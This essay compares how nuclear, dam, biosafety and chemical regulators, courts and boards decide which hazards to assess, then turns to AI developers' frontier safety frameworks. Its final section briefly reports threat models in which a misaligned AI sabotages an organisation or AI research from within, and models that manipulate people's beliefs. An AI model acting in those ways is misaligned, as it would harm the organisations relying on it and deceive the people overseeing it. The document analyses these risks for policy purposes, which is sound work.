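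As a result, a plant must have portable pumps, but the rule requires it to protect them only against the older, smaller flood. The plant-by-plant reviews generally ended without new orders, often because operators had already improved their defences or shown that they had enough safety margin. The majority's approach can work if those reviews are rigorous, and it avoids making a plant on high ground pay for protection it doesn't need. But a later manager can drop a voluntary improvement more easily than a required one. The commissioners also kept the older flood level in the rule despite newer, higher estimates, much as TEPCO in 2008 kept its old tsunami height in force despite having a much higher estimate on file.

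### Japan's power to apply new findings

Japan took the opposite approach after Fukushima. A 2012 change in the law required existing reactors to meet current safety standards and let a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, order an operator to modify or stop a plant that doesn't meet them. The authority doesn't have to show that the benefits exceed the costs.

The authority used this power in June 2019 over volcanic ash, which can clog the air filters of emergency generators and overload roofs. Kansai Electric had designed its Takahama, Ohi and Mihama plants for 10 cm of ash. New geological evidence suggested that an ancient eruption of Mount Daisen had been larger than scientists had thought, and the company raised its estimate for Takahama to about 22 cm. The authority ordered Kansai Electric to apply for approval of a revised design by the end of the year.

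The authority let the reactors keep running in the meantime because it saw no sign that Daisen was about to erupt. Separating the decision to accept the new ash depth from the decision to stop the reactors made the first decision much easier. Residents who thought the plants unsafe could still reasonably ask why a hazard that justified an order did not justify a shutdown. The authority approved the revised designs in 2021.

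Under the Japanese system, an operator that misses the deadline for a new requirement may have to stop its reactor. In March 2020 Kyushu Electric had to stop one at its Sendai plant because it hadn't finished a backup control facility intended to protect against terrorist attacks.

The disadvantage is that an operator can't know what its plant will eventually cost. Most of Japan's reactors stood idle for years after 2011, and the country burned more coal and gas instead, which caused harmful air pollution. The American regulator, the NRC, would have to weigh an upgrade's costs unless it invoked one of the exceptions, but it could have imposed an order much like the ash order by finding that adequate protection required it. The main difference is that if the regulator does nothing, the law in Japan already requires the plant to meet the current standard, while in the United States the old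 design basis stays in force.

### Oroville Dam

A regulator may also have enough power but see no need to use it. Oroville Dam in northern California, the tallest in the United States, belongs to the state's Department of Water Resources. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the dam's safety and licenses its hydroelectric plant. Besides its main concrete spillway, the dam had an emergency spillway, a low concrete wall from which water would run down a bare hillside.

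In October 2005, Friends of the River, the Sierra Club and the South Yuba River Citizens League asked FERC to make the department armour that hillside with concrete as a condition of a new licence. They warned that water could erode the slope and undermine the wall. FERC didn't require the armouring. Its engineers replied in 2006 that the spillway met the agency's guidelines, which allowed some damage in a rare, extreme flood.

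On 7 February 2017 the main spillway began to break up during heavy water releases. Operators reduced the flow to limit the damage, and on 11 February the lake rose over the emergency spillway for the first time in the dam's history. The flow over it peaked at about 12,500 cubic feet per second, only a few per cent of what it was supposed to handle, but the hillside eroded back towards the emergency spillway's wall so quickly that on 12 February the authorities told about 188,000 people to leave. Operators lowered the lake by increasing releases down the damaged main spillway, and the wall held.

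The groups had correctly identified the slope and the mechanism. They hadn't predicted the main spillway failure that started the emergency, but armouring the hillside would probably have made the evacuation unnecessary. Repairs and improvements to both spillways cost about $1.1 billion.

In a January 2018 report, an independent forensic team blamed a "long-term systemic failure" by the department, its regulators and the wider dam industry to recognise weaknesses in the design and the rock. Geological records from the dam's construction had described poor rock, but later reviewers repeated more reassuring assumptions without checking those records. The team also warned that physical inspections are not enough, and that someone has to check periodically whether the original design still makes sense.

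FERC could have required the armouring in 2006, and had no equivalent of the NRC's backfit rule to satisfy. It could also have made the department test the hillside. Its engineers checked the spillway against a guideline that allowed for damage, and did not establish how far the damage would go.

### What Executive Order 14300 changes

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations. The White House's *Executive Order 14300* (2025) criticises the agency for trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without properly considering the costs of doing so. It notes that only two of the reactors the NRC has authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation, and that other energy sources also harm health.

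The last point is serious because if a safety requirement stops a reactor from being built and a coal plant runs in its place, the deaths from air pollution don't appear in any reactor's safety review. The order is less convincing on why so few reactors exist. Longstreth and colleagues, who favour nuclear expansion, attribute the collapse of a planned revival after 2008 largely to the recession, cheap shale gas and falling wind prices, though they also mention regulatory costs.

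The White House gave the NRC 18 months to complete the rules, and in March 2026 officials still expected to meet the 23 November deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) shows that by September the planned date for the main reactor rule had slipped to February 2027.

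The NRC proposed that rule in July in response to an instruction to set "stringent thresholds" for demanding design changes during construction. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the agency would no longer be able to order changes to a certified design merely to make reactors more alike. The NRC could still act on safety grounds, so losing this power would matter little for a flagged hazard.

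The new definitions of events inside and beyond the design basis could matter more. The White House wants safety assessments to concentrate on "credible, realistic risks", with numerical thresholds where feasible. Applicants would still have to address events beyond the design basis, but not necessarily with the most dependable equipment. Clear thresholds would be better than unexplained judgement, provided applicants also have to add up the risks they leave out.

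Operators could also use probabilistic risk assessment to show that a change to a plant needs no advance approval. The NRC argues that this would free its reviewers from trivial requests, though the method still misses any hazard left off the list.

*Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) reports that in September the NRC proposed a separate rule that would, among other things, update how it sets new requirements for existing plants. The backfit rule covers that process. Nuclear Innovation Alliance lists the final version of the proposed rule for the end of March 2027, so the tests described above still apply for now.

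The White House also told the NRC to set up a faster route for designs that the Energy or Defense Department has already tested, and not to revisit risks those departments had addressed. The NRC's final rule, issued in October 2026, lets applicants reuse the departments' data. Valar Atomics, a reactor developer, supported the rule, and the Union of Concerned Scientists worried about independent oversight, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. In response, the NRC added a passage confirming that its safety standards stay the same. Repeating a sound fuel test would be wasteful, but the reviewer has to know which conclusions depend on location, because testing a reactor in a desert provides no information about a commercial site beside a river.

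The NRC is also narrowing the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts. Under a rule published in November, the committee would lose its right to recommend new regulations and get an answer within 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The change takes effect in February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections by 17 December.

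Critics worry most about the NRC's independence. The White House budget office now reviews the agency's safety rules, and the president has fired one commissioner, Christopher Hanson. In *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen, 2026), Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists says the orders have "essentially broken the independence of the NRC". Senator Shelley Moore Capito, a Republican who chairs the committee that oversees the agency, sees the order as complementing the reforms Congress passed in 2024. The commissioners still have a legal duty to order whatever adequate protection requires, but whether they do so will depend partly on whether they think they can keep their jobs if they do.

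### Fewer inspection hours

A regulator can order a repair only if it knows something needs repairing. The inspection cut that the NRC commissioners approved in March 2026 reduces inspections at a typical plant from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026). Inspections peaked at nearly 2,400 hours a year between 2007 and 2012. Every operating plant keeps at least two resident inspectors.

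The NRC (2026) justifies the cut by citing the industry's good record and says inspectors will be able to concentrate on areas such as engineering and emergency preparedness. But the staff proposal that Nilsen describes cut emergency preparedness hours by 56%, the largest percentage cut of any area. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, defended the reductions by saying that inspections in the mature programmes produce few findings. An unnamed NRC staff member told Nilsen that inspectors had found significant problems the plants had missed. The staff member did not, however, expect the cuts to lead to a major accident.

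Groom's argument has some force, because an inspector who finds nothing year after year could be more useful elsewhere. But few findings can also mean that operators behave well because they expect an inspection. The record so far doesn't show which explanation is right, because it all comes from the old inspection schedule. Burns, who dissented in 2019, didn't object to a reduction in itself this time, but said the agency had to check afterwards whether it had made the right decision.

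Commissioner Bradley Crowell voted for most of the changes but explained his doubts in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*. He recalled that investigators of Three Mile Island had blamed the NRC for concentrating on new licences and neglecting operating plants. He also objected to the staff's plan to abolish a team inspection that checks whether each plant finds and corrects its own problems. The staff had argued that the inspection had produced no finding above the lowest level of significance in ten years. Crowell replied that it was meant to catch weaknesses before they became significant, and he backed two colleagues who wanted to keep a smaller version every three years.

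The new threshold for recording problems makes that inspection more important. Some faults that inspectors used to write up will now appear only in the operator's own files, and nobody yet knows how many. Crowell wanted the staff to explain by the end of 2026 what evidence would show that the changes had weakened oversight. The number of findings can't show this, because the NRC expects it to fall under the new threshold even if nothing at the plants changes. To get that evidence, inspectors from outside a plant would have to read its problem reports. At Davis-Besse, staff had recorded the rust-coloured deposits in such reports two years before anyone found the hole.

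## Courts, legislatures and independent boards

Sometimes the operator and the regulator agree that a hazard doesn't belong in a review. In December 2001 PG&E asked the NRC for a licence to store spent fuel at Diablo Canyon in up to 140 casks on concrete pads. A local group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, and the Sierra Club wanted the environmental review to cover a terrorist attack on the casks. The NRC refused, and PG&E agreed with the agency. The local group then went to court.

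### The Diablo Canyon ruling

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions in advance, but leaves the decisions to them. The NRC argued that, as a matter of law, such a study never had to include terrorism. In June 2006 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed. Thomas (2006), in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, rejected all four of the agency's reasons:

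| The NRC's reason | The court's answer |
| --- | --- |
| An attack is too remote from the decision to grant a licence | The NRC asserted this without answering the group's claim that the casks would attract an attack |
| Nobody can calculate the probability | Analysts can study likely weapons, weak points and releases without one |
| NEPA doesn't require a worst-case analysis | The group had asked for the range of likely effects, not the worst |
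| A public process is the wrong place for security secrets | Secrecy can change the procedure but doesn't cancel the duty |

The NRC's own actions weakened its case. Since 1977 it had required plants to plan against a defined group of attackers, and after the attacks of September 2001 it had begun a "top to bottom" security review. Thomas found it hard to see how the agency could prepare for a threat and also call it too speculative to study. In 1983 the NRC had also proposed using expert judgement for accident causes with little data, including sabotage.

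The court is right that a study can show which casks are vulnerable without estimating how often terrorists will attack. But an agency comparing the value of a thicker cask with that of a flood wall still needs an estimate of that frequency, and the court didn't provide a way to make one.

The group also wanted a hearing on security at the whole plant, but the court held that a case about a storage licence was the wrong place for one.

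#### A new study with the same result

The Supreme Court declined to hear PG&E's appeal in January 2007. By August, NRC staff had written the missing analysis, which covered ground assaults and the impact of a large aircraft. They concluded that even in the most severe plausible attack, the nearest resident would probably receive a dose well below 5 rem, the normal annual limit for a nuclear worker. They found no significant effect on the environment, so the agency didn't have to prepare a full impact statement.

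The result depended on which attacks the staff considered plausible, and that list was secret. Mothers for Peace suspected that the staff had left out an attack that set fire to the fuel and its zirconium cladding, because the published doses were so small. The group asked for a closed hearing where it could see the scenarios. The NRC refused, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the refusal in February 2011. Thomas (2011), in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, questioned the agency's claim that it would be impracticable to argue over alternative attacks, but accepted that a hearing could expose secrets. The staff had assured the commissioners that it knew about the fire scenario and that the scenario didn't change its conclusion.

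Eight and a half years after its first petition, the group had forced the agency to analyse the hazard. The staff may well have been right about the casks, which are sturdy and hold fuel that doesn't disperse easily, but neither the group nor anyone else outside the agency could check the analysis.

### The opposite ruling in New Jersey

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applied the Ninth Circuit's 2006 ruling as narrowly as it could. New Jersey's environmental department had asked it to study a possible aircraft attack on the Oyster Creek reactor before renewing the plant's licence. The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2007) rejected the request. The commissioners said they would obey the ruling at Diablo Canyon but still thought it was wrong. The refusal was lawful because an appeals court's rulings bind an agency only within that court's region.

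New Jersey sued, but the Third Circuit ruled against it in March 2009 on two independent grounds (Roth, 2009, *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*).

One reason was causation. The Supreme Court had required a "reasonably close causal relationship" between an agency's decision and an environmental effect, similar to the test for liability in an injury lawsuit. For an aircraft to hit Oyster Creek, a criminal would have to attack and the agencies responsible for stopping him would have to fail. The NRC doesn't control the airspace, so Roth doubted that studying such an attack would help the commission do its job. She also noted that the Diablo Canyon case had involved new construction, whereas Oyster Creek already existed.

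The other ground was that the NRC had already analysed sabotage. In its 1996 general study of licence renewals, it had concluded that sabotage would release no more radiation than a severe accident starting inside the plant. New Jersey had offered no evidence to the contrary, though it had the burden of showing that a better analysis was possible.

In *Circuit-Splitting the Atom*, NRC lawyer Ryan Lighty (2014) illustrates the causation argument with a bomb in a coffee shop. Few people, he points out, would say the owner caused the deaths by opening the shop. But a safety review isn't meant to assign blame. Although the NRC can't stop an aircraft, it can decide how far apart the casks stand and whether a wall surrounds them. A coffee shop, unlike a nuclear plant, also isn't required to plan for an armed assault.

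Roth's second ground is more persuasive, but it addresses only the consequences of an attack and leaves out the frequency. If a severe accident happened once in 100,000 years, and a successful attack happened just as often and did equal harm, the total risk would double, even though an attack is "no worse" than an accident. The NRC answered that its security rules kept the likelihood small. In June 2026 it proposed loosening those rules, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that the changes would leave plants more open to attack. If the NRC adopts them, its assurance about likelihood will need checking again.

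Because of the two rulings, the NRC studies terrorism in environmental reviews in the western states but not elsewhere. In 2006 the Department of Energy lost a similar case over a biological laboratory in California and chose to cover deliberate attacks in its reviews nationwide. Lighty considers both policies workable. The department's experience at least suggests that an agency with nuclear secrets can do such reviews routinely.

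### Why courts order explanations

In 2006 the Ninth Circuit could not order the NRC to require stronger casks, because NEPA entitled the group that sued only to a study. Congress gave the judgement about adequate protection to the NRC, and judges with no engineering staff have good reason not to replace it with their own. They can check whether the agency considered the hazard, whether its reasons fit the evidence, and whether it followed the required procedure. If the agency fails any of these checks, the judges usually send the decision back, and the agency may reach the same result for better reasons.

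A case over the Navy's redevelopment of a site in downtown San Diego had the same outcome. The 2006 precedent required the Navy to address the possibility of a terrorist attack, and it did. In *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016), the Ninth Circuit found the Navy's analysis sufficient.

Requiring a new explanation can lead an agency to study a hazard it had dismissed, even if no equipment has to change. In 2012 the appeals court in Washington, D.C. rejected the NRC's view that spent-fuel pools wouldn't leak harmfully during extra decades of storage, because the agency had relied on past leaks and its own inspection programme. The NRC then analysed how leaks could start, spread and go unnoticed. The court accepted the new study in 2016, and nobody had to rebuild a pool.

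Courts have since become more reluctant to ask for this. In May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled 8–0 that judges owe agencies substantial deference over the content of environmental reviews, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). The Washington court relied on that decision when two groups argued that the NRC had neglected ageing parts and climate change in its 2024 study of licence renewals. According to FindLaw's *Beyond Nuclear, Inc. v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, the agency's newer accident estimates averaged about 120 times lower than the 1996 ceiling, which the agency already considered small. The other factors it had examined raised the risk only four- or fivefold. The court ruled against the groups, which had not disputed that margin.

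That margin is a good reason to ignore a modest error, though not an overlooked hazard that disables several safeguards at once.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed limiting the reviews to effects with a reasonable connection to radiological safety or national security and ending public comment on drafts, according to the State Attorneys General's *Comments of Attorneys General* (2026). Terrorism appears to meet that test, but a group like Mothers for Peace would have fewer opportunities to point out an omitted attack scenario before the agency decides. The attorneys general of 14 states want the proposal withdrawn, and they note that the NRC lists lost information and lower public confidence among the proposal's disadvantages.

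### The animal disease laboratory in Kansas

A legislature can do what these courts could not, because it controls funding. It can also rewrite the law, as Parliament did for external walls after Grenfell and Congress did for aircraft certification after the 737 MAX crashes. Both acted only after people had died, whereas in Kansas Congress intervened before construction began.

In January 2009 the Department of Homeland Security chose a site in Manhattan, Kansas, for a laboratory to replace its ageing animal disease laboratory on Plum Island, off Long Island. Scientists there would study foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious viral disease of cattle and pigs. Roughly a tenth of American cattle lived within 200 miles of the site. Congress's auditors found that the department lacked the evidence to conclude that this work would be as safe on the mainland as on an island.

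In the department's 2010 budget, Congress barred it from spending construction money until it had completed a risk assessment specific to that site and the National Academies had evaluated the assessment.

In November 2010, the Academies' committee used the Department of Homeland Security's own figures to calculate a nearly 70% chance that, within 50 years, a release would cause an infection outside the laboratory. An outbreak would cost between $9 billion and $50 billion. The committee thought the true risk could be higher, because the department's assessment had dealt poorly with some ways the virus might escape and with work on large animals carrying the most dangerous pathogens. The department objected that the figure didn't reflect safeguards it planned to add.

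Congress ordered a second assessment and a second evaluation. The new assessment, finished in early 2012, put the chance at about 0.11% over 50 years. Converted to yearly rates, the two estimates look like this:

| Assessment | Over 50 years | Per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | About 70% | About 1 in 42 |
| 2012 | About 0.11% | About 1 in 45,000 |

The estimated yearly risk had fallen by a factor of about 1,000 in less than two years, before the laboratory was built. Some of the drop was real, because the architects had developed the design much further and strengthened the containment areas against tornadoes, which let the analysts give credit for specific equipment. But the analysts had also changed their models and their assumptions about how much virus could escape and how often staff would make mistakes.

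The Academies' second committee called the new assessment a substantial improvement but did not believe its central number. It found that the analysts had used optimistic and poorly supported rates of human error, underestimated the amount of available virus, and mishandled failures that depend on one another. In many places the committee couldn't reproduce the results. It judged the assessment an insufficient basis for deciding how risky the laboratory would be.

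That left Congress without a reliable estimate. By Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula for flawed arguments, someone who gave the second assessment a 90% chance of being right, and otherwise believed the first, would put the risk over 50 years at:

0.9 × 0.11% + 0.1 × 70% ≈ 7.1%

This is about 65 times the revised figure. The first estimate had faults too, so 7% is no more than an illustration.

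Despite the Academies' doubts, Congress provided $404 million for construction in January 2014, and the laboratory opened in May 2023 at a cost of about $1.25 billion. The law had required an evaluation but did not require it to be favourable. Members also had other considerations, including the poor state of Plum Island and the Kansas senators' desire for the project. Still, the funding condition led to two public critiques and helped make the building stronger. To make the Academies' doubts decisive, Congress could have made the money depend on a finding that the assessment was sound.

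### Three boards that can only recommend

Congress rarely follows a single building this closely. For routine scrutiny, it has created boards that are independent of both operator and regulator. The NTSB investigates transport accidents and the CSB investigates chemical ones. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, founded in 1988, oversees the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites, where the department is both owner and regulator. Unlike the NTSB and CSB, which mostly respond to accidents, it can act before one happens.

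| Board | Access to evidence | Who must reply | Power to order changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NTSB | Takes charge of wreckage and records; can subpoena | The transportation secretary, within 90 days | None |
| CSB | Can enter sites and subpoena | The EPA and the labor secretary, within 180 days | None |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Standing access to sites and documents; own staff at major sites | The energy secretary, publicly, normally within 45 days | None |

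A company that gets a recommendation from the NTSB or the CSB has no general legal duty to answer it.

Independent boards can be slow to get information they are legally entitled to. Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, resisted the CSB's subpoenas after the 2010 explosion, and the board didn't win on appeal until 2014. In 2018 the Department of Energy issued an order restricting the defence board's access to information and staff. Congress responded the next year by strengthening the board's legal right of access.

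#### Acceptance rates

All three boards report strong records. The NTSB has issued more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967, and recipients have acted acceptably on over 80% of those it has closed. The CSB has issued about 1,000 and closed more than four-fifths of them. Energy secretaries have accepted nearly all of the defence board's 60 or so recommendations, at least in part.

These figures measure different things. The NTSB's figure counts actions that the board judged good enough. The CSB's figure includes some recommendations that it closed after an unacceptable response. An energy secretary who accepts a recommendation is promising work that may take many years. Each figure also gives a new checklist the same weight as a nationwide rule, although recipients will naturally adopt the checklist first.

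The NTSB began urging railways to install automatic train braking around 1970. Over the following decades, it investigated more than 150 accidents that the system could have prevented, in which about 300 people died. Congress required the system on many lines in 2008, after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and railways finished installing it in 2020.

The Federal Railroad Administration had a case for waiting, because it estimated that the costs would exceed the safety benefits by about 20 to 1. The NTSB doesn't have to weigh costs in this way, which makes it freer to name a hazard but is also a good argument against letting it give orders. If it could compel every measure it favoured, it would either have to start weighing costs as the regulator does or impose some very expensive mistakes.

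#### When a recommendation worked

In February 2010 an explosion at the unfinished Kleen Energy power station in Connecticut killed six workers. Crews had been cleaning pipes by blowing natural gas through them. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) recommended that regulators ban the practice. OSHA didn't, but in 2011 Connecticut did, and the National Fire Protection Association issued a standard against it. Builders could clean the pipes with compressed air instead, so the change cost them little. The CSB had also made recommendations to several bodies, each of which could act independently.

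The US Chemical Safety Board recommended extending federal safety rules to cover more reactive chemical hazards. Only OSHA and the EPA could do this, and they had to reply to the board but didn't have to agree. Many companies would also have had to pay for new analyses.

A public reply to a safety warning has more effect if the official who signs it also controls the plant. In 2009 the US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board warned that an earthquake could start a fire in the plutonium building at Los Alamos and expose people outside the site to more than 100 times the Energy Department's guideline dose of 25 rem. The energy secretary accepted the board's recommendation. Staff removed flammable material and moved plutonium into sturdier containers, which they could do long before engineers finished strengthening the building.

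None of this can start unless somebody makes a formal recommendation, which Arkema's insurer never did about the floods at Crosby.

#### The boards in 2026

The NTSB is in the strongest position. It kept working after President Trump removed its vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025 and Brown sued. In January 2026 it finished its investigation of the collision between an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington's Reagan National Airport, which had killed 67 people a year earlier. It blamed the FAA for placing a helicopter route too close to a runway's approach path and for not acting on warnings. The FAA had records of more than 15,000 close encounters between helicopters and airliners near the airport in just over three years. The NTSB could find this pattern because it had the right to see the data, but it looked only after the crash.

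In its 2026 budget, the White House proposed closing the Chemical Safety Board (CSB), arguing that the EPA and OSHA could do its work and, unlike the board, could make rules. Combining investigation and rule-making might avoid some duplication. But neither agency is likely to investigate gaps in its own rules, such as the gap on reactive chemicals, as readily as an outsider would. The board survived the proposal and is investigating the Longview tank collapse.

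The defence board has the strongest right to a reply, but it lost the ability to use it in 2025, when it fell below the three members it needs to issue a formal recommendation. It still lacked a quorum at the start of 2026. Its staff could still visit weapons sites and write reports, but only a formal recommendation obliges the energy secretary to accept or reject it in public.

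## How AI developers choose which risks to assess

AI developers largely write their own rules for which risks to assess, whereas a federal rule determines whether a chemical plant needs a hazard analysis. Each developer sets out its rules in a document usually called a frontier safety framework. There it lists its threat models, which are specific ways its AI models could cause serious harm, and specifies which AI models it will assess and when. The developer can also rewrite the framework. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026.

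Three of these frameworks draw the boundary in different places:

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main risks | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misaligned AI |
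| Models | Released models, and internal ones that pose significantly more risk | Frontier models before release, and internal agents that substantially advance the frontier | Models that reach a critical capability, before release or before large-scale internal use in AI research |
| Level of harm | Existential threats or destabilised global systems | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Severe harm |
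| Final decision | Chief executive and one designated officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |

The minimum level of harm a developer sets can by itself exclude many risks. A cyberattack that caused $20 billion of damage would be 20 times the $1 billion threshold in California's frontier AI law, but well below OpenAI's threshold. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense and gives no general figure.

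### Anthropic's scope rules

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report must cover at least four threat models:

- people with basic technical training use AI to make known types of chemical or biological weapon;
- a well-resourced team uses AI in place of scarce experts to develop a new weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19;
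- a misaligned AI system, one that acts against its developers' intentions, sabotages an organisation that relies on it and so makes a later global catastrophe much more likely;
- AI automates or dramatically speeds up research, above all research on AI itself.

Anthropic also has to publish its criteria for choosing threat models. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), the company gave priority to sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by about half or more, for example from 2% to 3%. An increase from 2% to 2.2% would fall below that threshold, although few people would consider it minor.

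Anthropic's risk reports cover every model it has released by a chosen coverage date. They include an internal model only if the company decides that it could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Any internal model that does large-scale research fully autonomously qualifies automatically. Through this rule, outsiders learned in August 2026 about Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than Anthropic's Mythos 5. The company had no plans to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), so a review tied to product launches would have missed it.

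The coverage date can be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic introduced this rule in version 3.4, explaining that it wanted thorough reports without having to add late changes at short notice. It used the full 30 days straight away. Its report of 14 August covered the company's activities up to 15 July, so it left out Claude Opus 5, which was released after that date. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis, but a change to its safeguards can generally wait for the next report.

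Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report. Other employees comment on its weaknesses, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to do the same. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has an oversight role, normally receive the report after those two have approved it.

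The same two people propose changes to the policy, including its threat models, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. British nuclear operators also set the scope of their own reviews, but a regulator then assesses the result. Anthropic's policy has no equivalent step for most reports, although outsiders have examined parts of them. For example, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the section on automated research in February's report.

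### Pointing to competitors

Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contained a simpler promise that the company would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy had included a commitment to pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

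The February rewrite separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The stated reason was that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most capable models.

Anthropic allows itself to argue from marginal risk, judging its models against the danger that other companies' models pose anyway. If it finds high risk across the industry and relies partly on this argument to go ahead, it has to compare its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report.

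Suppose five companies offer models that could help someone build the same weapon, and an attacker needs only one of them. Each company can truthfully argue that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, although the danger would disappear if all five withdrew theirs. Requiring extra signatures on the argument doesn't fix this flaw. Anthropic recognises the problem and says that outside bodies should ideally decide whether every developer's safety argument is good enough. In its February report, Anthropic estimated both the risk its models added and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. It rated the risks as low, so it had little need for the comparison.

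OpenAI's April 2025 framework similarly lets the company relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind argues that one company's precautions do much less good if the rest of the field doesn't adopt them, though it doesn't state this as a formal exception.

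Anthropic has also promised to delay development in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such a case, it will delay until it matches them. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

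### Insiders and the 2025 security standard

A developer can also narrow its scope by deciding which attackers its defences have to stop. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is a set of stronger protections against the theft and misuse of its models. A footnote had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under the influence of a state from the attackers the standard had to stop. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed the footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. A sophisticated insider meant, roughly, someone who had or could request continuing access to the systems that process a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work).

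Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the standard. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, criticised the company for quietly weakening a requirement just before having to meet it.

Anthropic explained its reasoning in the policy's list of changes. It expected the main danger from known types of weapon to come from large numbers of users gaining access to unguarded models, which a failure of the filters was more likely to cause than a theft. It also said that few employees were capable of stealing a model. For automated research, the company was more worried about AI systems sabotaging its work from within, which doesn't require a theft.

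Anthropic's exclusion of insider theft is the AI equivalent of screening out a hazard as too unlikely. The company gave a reason that outsiders could examine, which is more than many industrial reviews provide. But the number of possible thieves is a poor guide to how many people might end up with the model, because one thief could publish it. Anthropic also gave no frequency for insider theft and named no event that would make it reconsider. Without a frequency, nobody can add this risk to those of the other excluded hazards, as an inspector could with a chemical plant's list of discarded hazards.

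### Persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI's first framework, a draft from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. When OpenAI assessed GPT-4o in 2024, persuasion was the only one of the four categories to reach "medium", so it set the model's overall rating.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its safety framework. The new framework tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, and new compared with what people could already do, and if its harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of influence operations. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni told Fortune that the change looked like a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming.

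Google DeepMind did the opposite that September and added harmful manipulation to its critical capabilities. The new category covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. The company said the addition built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people. The definition leaves a lot to judgement, because it doesn't specify how many people must change their minds, or by how much.

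The disagreement is largely about timing. OpenAI's remaining controls work mostly after a model's release, when investigators find a propaganda campaign and ban its accounts. That may be soon enough if such campaigns work slowly and other people have time to respond, but not if a model could swing a close election in the final week. A company that wants to rule out that possibility has to test for it before release.

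OpenAI moved persuasion to a different set of controls without denying that it was a hazard. This can work well if someone checks those controls. Otherwise the hazard may be missed by both sets, as the outside wall was at Grenfell Tower. A framework that required OpenAI to report how well its other controls limit persuasion would make that less likely.

### Moving a threshold

A company can keep a risk on its list but change the threshold at which it counts. Anthropic did this in May 2026 for the risk of AI helping to create new chemical and biological weapons. The earlier threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers. The new one requires AI that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts a weapons project would otherwise need.

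In the August report, Anthropic said its models might give significant help to those attackers but didn't meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The same finding might have met the old threshold, in which case Anthropic would have planned to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use.

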